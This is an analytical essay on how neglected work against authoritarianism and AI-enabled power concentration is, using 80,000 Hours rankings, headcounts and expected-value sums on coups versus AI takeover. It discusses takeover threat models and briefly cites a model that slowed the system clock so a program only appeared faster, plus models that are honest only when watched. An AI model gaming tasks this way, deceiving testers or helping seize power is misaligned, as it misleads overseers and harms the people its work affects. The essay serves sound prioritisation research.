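A commenter on Linsefors and Amber Dawn's 2023 post on neglected solutions made the same distinction more bluntly, writing that systems change is basically politics, "which is not a neglected area", but that they expected to find many neglected interventions within it. They gave the example of Taiwan's experiments with new ways of running a democracy.

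The argument became more urgent in early 2025, when *Is American democracy at risk?* appeared in the first weeks of Donald Trump's second presidency. It rated the defence of American democracy as fairly neglected because little work seemed to be under way compared with the threat. Commenters were divided. One thought effective altruists should do little to combat authoritarianism because it was not "particularly tractable or neglected". Another saw no shortage of money or legal talent for challenging the president in court, and wanted evidence that a particular legal issue was neglected. A third had expected the area to be well covered but found it "far more ignored than I think is reasonable".

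When protests broke out across the country, the author suggested that the neglectedness rating might need to change. But protests add nobody to the people who study how a president could misuse AI, and few to those who could argue a constitutional case. A better test is whether a particular legal issue is neglected, because it counts only people who could do the same work.

AI came up in this debate mainly as a reason to care more about who governs. One commenter called it a major failure to have this administration in power so close to the arrival of transformative AI. Even the commenter who thought work against authoritarianism was not neglected made an exception for AI policy. This person wrote that effective altruists should be clear about what the new administration meant for the idea that democracies must beat China.

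*Politics is an EA blindspot*, another post from 2025, argued that individual politicians were probably the most important people in AI governance, yet effective altruists hardly discussed them in public. The most direct statement about crowding is in the comments, where one commenter doubted that the movement could add much to the money, lobbying and attention that American politics already attracts, and called it "a pretty saturated field". One reply was that neglectedness is often an unhelpful guide, and that people who work on elections keep finding surprising opportunities. Another commenter said it made no sense to score "politics" as a single cause.

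An estimate from the same discussion shows why a crowded field can still be worth joining. Before the 2024 election, one participant spent an hour or two estimating that a Kamala Harris victory would lead to about $16 billion more in international aid over her term. By that estimate, someone who raised her chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points would have added $1.6 million of aid in expectation. Crowding makes even that small change hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that trying is a poor use of money.

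Crowding doesn't seem to have decided what people did, either. According to a comment on the same post, effective altruism's leading funder was among the ten largest donors in the 2024 election cycle. *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, a 2026 post by someone who had joined anti-fascist protests in Toronto, lists likely reasons for the movement's silence: the issue seems short-term and partisan, it doesn't suit methods such as randomised trials, and attention is limited. The list doesn't include the number of people already working on the issue. A commenter added that the Centre for Effective Altruism had not allowed talks on democracy at its San Francisco conference, citing the rules for American charities. The commenter suspected the real reason was fear of the administration, though someone at the centre thought haste was a more likely explanation than strategy.

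### How 80,000 Hours changed its ranking

80,000 Hours has defined the problem in several ways since 2020, and the table shows how it counted existing work each time.

| Date | Problem | Existing work it counted | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stable totalitarianism | No count | Possibly as pressing as the top problems |
| September 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | Nobody full time | Not stated |
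| June 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | Nobody directly; $10–100 million a year on related work | Sometimes recommended |
| April 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | No count | Not stated |
| About September 2025 | Extreme power concentration | A few dozen people | Highest priority |

Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. Hilton (2022), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, knew of nobody investigating it full time. A much longer version, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), counted existing work both narrowly and broadly. It found nobody working directly on the problem, but estimated that think tanks and research institutes spent $10 million to $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions. It also suggested that much of NATO countries' military spending, which totalled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, could be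 included, because most countries would want to stop a totalitarian superpower. Counting only 0.1% of that total would add about $1.2 billion, roughly twelve times the upper estimate for think tanks and research institutes.

The think-tank estimate looks low, since the National Endowment for Democracy alone had been receiving about $315 million a year. 80,000 Hours accepted that if even a small fraction of the wider spending was effective, an extra person would matter much less. But it still called the problem highly neglected, and it thought almost none of these institutions were considering the worst routes, such as a technological breakthrough that made large-scale conquest possible again.

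It ranked stable totalitarianism below its top problems because the outcome seemed unlikely. Its rough calculation for the next century multiplied three guesses to get about 0.3%: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Raising the chance of success to 50% would give about 3%, which would change the problem's total score as much as a tenfold difference in the number of people working on it.

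80,000 Hours' short profile from April 2025, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew mainly on the coups report and didn't discuss neglectedness. The full profile, published about five months later, placed AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and gave the small number of specialists as one reason. 80,000 Hours now ranks it second of three nearly tied problems, behind loss of control of advanced AI and ahead of engineered pandemics.

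Neglectedness supports that ranking but can't explain why it is so much higher than stable totalitarianism's. By the direct count, a few dozen people were working on the newer problem and none on stable totalitarianism. The larger change was in which harms counted. Stable totalitarianism required a regime that demanded complete obedience, dominated much of the world and never fell. The 2025 profile also covers a company that outgrows every government and rulers who keep people comfortable but powerless. 80,000 Hours thought some of the forces behind these outcomes, such as AI replacing human workers, were "decently likely".

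Despite this ranking, the profile advises most people, except those well placed to help, only to keep the risk in mind. Publicising the danger could give ambitious people ideas or start a race to seize power. 80,000 Hours therefore considers detailed descriptions of how a takeover might work more dangerous than work on audits and transparency, which would hardly help someone plotting one. The three-factor formula assumes that an extra worker helps, but in a field this small, one careless newcomer could set back everyone else.

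### When a smaller catastrophe might prevent a larger one

When Davidson presented the coups report on LessWrong in April 2025, he wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He added in a footnote that the case for working to prevent coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, because so few people do.

The headcounts seem to support him. AI safety has about 1,100 people and AI-enabled power concentration about a dozen, so a problem a tenth as serious still has about nine times as much at stake per worker. This assumes that the two kinds of takeover are equally likely and equally preventable, and that AI safety work does nothing to stop coups. If 10% of that work carries over, the effective workforce against coups is about 122 and the advantage disappears:

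0.1 × 1,100 ÷ 122 ≈ 0.9

The commenter who suggested that a human takeover might prevent a worse AI takeover, by ending the race between developers, was replying to this footnote. On the commenter's figures, a coup costs 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover costs all of it. If p is the chance of an AI takeover without the coup, and the coup removes that risk, then stopping the coup changes the expected value of the future by

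(1 − p) − 0.9 = 0.1 − p

Stopping the coup saves 5% of the future's value if p is 5%, but loses 10% if p is 20%. This calculation doesn't include the number of people working on coups. A small workforce makes each extra person's effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad, so if p were 20%, neglectedness would be a reason to stay out of the field.

Other participants questioned the assumptions. One pointed out that if AI systems helped someone seize a country and then handed him the power, they were probably well aligned. An AI takeover would have been unlikely in that world anyway, so the right value of p might be well below most people's overall estimate. Another questioned whether a coup would remove the risk, since other countries might keep racing and a world that had failed to prevent the coup would probably have neglected basic AI safety as well.

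If q is the chance of an AI takeover after the coup, the change in value becomes

(1 − p) − 0.9 × (1 − q)

If p is 20%, stopping the coup does good as long as q is above about 11%. So two people can agree on every headcount and on how bad each takeover would be, but still disagree about whether preventing coups helps.

Davidson replied that his footnote had assumed that work against coups would leave the risk of AI takeover unchanged, and he gave reasons to expect that it would usually reduce that risk. Developers would have more reason to race if winning the AI race could give someone personal control of the world and losing it could mean domination by a rival. Misaligned AI could also gain influence by offering power to greedy people, which would be harder if good safeguards stopped those people from taking power.

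80,000 Hours is less sure, concluding in its profile that the net effect of power concentration on other AI risks is unclear. It accepts that concentration could reduce reckless competition and limit access to dangerous technology, but says the struggle to become the sole AI developer could lead powerful people to take greater risks. It still considers the problem worth working on.

### Counting misalignment by the same rule

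Misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, is the problem people most often compare with AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours counts only direct work on each problem. A sceptic may reply that judges, reporters and election monitors also restrain power. But anyone who counts them should also count the people outside AI safety who make software reliable and secure towards work on misalignment.

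| Boundary | Misalignment | AI-enabled power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: risks from advanced AI | About 1,000 | About a dozen full time, a few dozen in all |
| Middle: technology now in use | Perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Broad: all related general work | No good figure, but probably very large | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The middle range for misalignment is a guess based on 80,000 Hours' estimate that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI. Some of them make current models follow instructions more reliably, even if they don't think of this as safety research.

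Under the narrow definition, about 80 times as many people work on misalignment as on power concentration. Under the middle definition, the ranges overlap so much that either problem could have more workers. Under the broad definition, misalignment may well have more, because so many companies employ staff to test and secure their software. Power concentration looks clearly more crowded only if the sceptic compares its broad count with the narrow count for misalignment, which makes the power concentration workforce 10 to 100 times as large.

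The broad counts matter only as far as general work carries over to misalignment, and ordinary software testing may carry over poorly. Conventional programs follow rules that people wrote, so an engineer can often trace a fault to a particular line. Training adjusts trillions of numbers inside an AI model, and nobody can read the model's goals from them. Testers can check its behaviour, but a model that is always honest may look the same in training as one that is honest only when it might get caught. In an example from 80,000 Hours, researchers asked an OpenAI model to make a program run faster, and it slowed the computer's clock so that the program only seemed faster. General work on computer security should carry over better, because it makes models harder to steal or alter.

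Courts and privacy law may help more with power concentration than software testing does with misalignment. Someone who believes this can give general work more weight when assessing power concentration than when assessing misalignment without being inconsistent, but the justification is how much that work helps with each problem, not the number of judges.

Commercial incentives complicate the comparison. Some people at AI companies expect to solve alignment in the normal course of building their products, and customers do want systems that follow instructions. But that demand gives companies a reason to make systems that seem obedient, which may not be enough to solve alignment. The corresponding hope for power concentration is that people who hold power today will defend their own power.

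The comparison depends heavily on the carry-over fractions. Suppose that a million people work on software reliability and security, with a carry-over fraction of 0.1%, and that 100,000 people work to restrain power in general, with a carry-over fraction of 0.5%. Adding the people who work on each problem directly gives an effective workforce of about 2,000 for misalignment and 512 for power concentration. The gap shrinks from about 80-fold to fourfold, which is small enough that a different returns curve could erase it. If the carry-over fraction for restraining power in general were 2%, the two problems would be about equally crowded.
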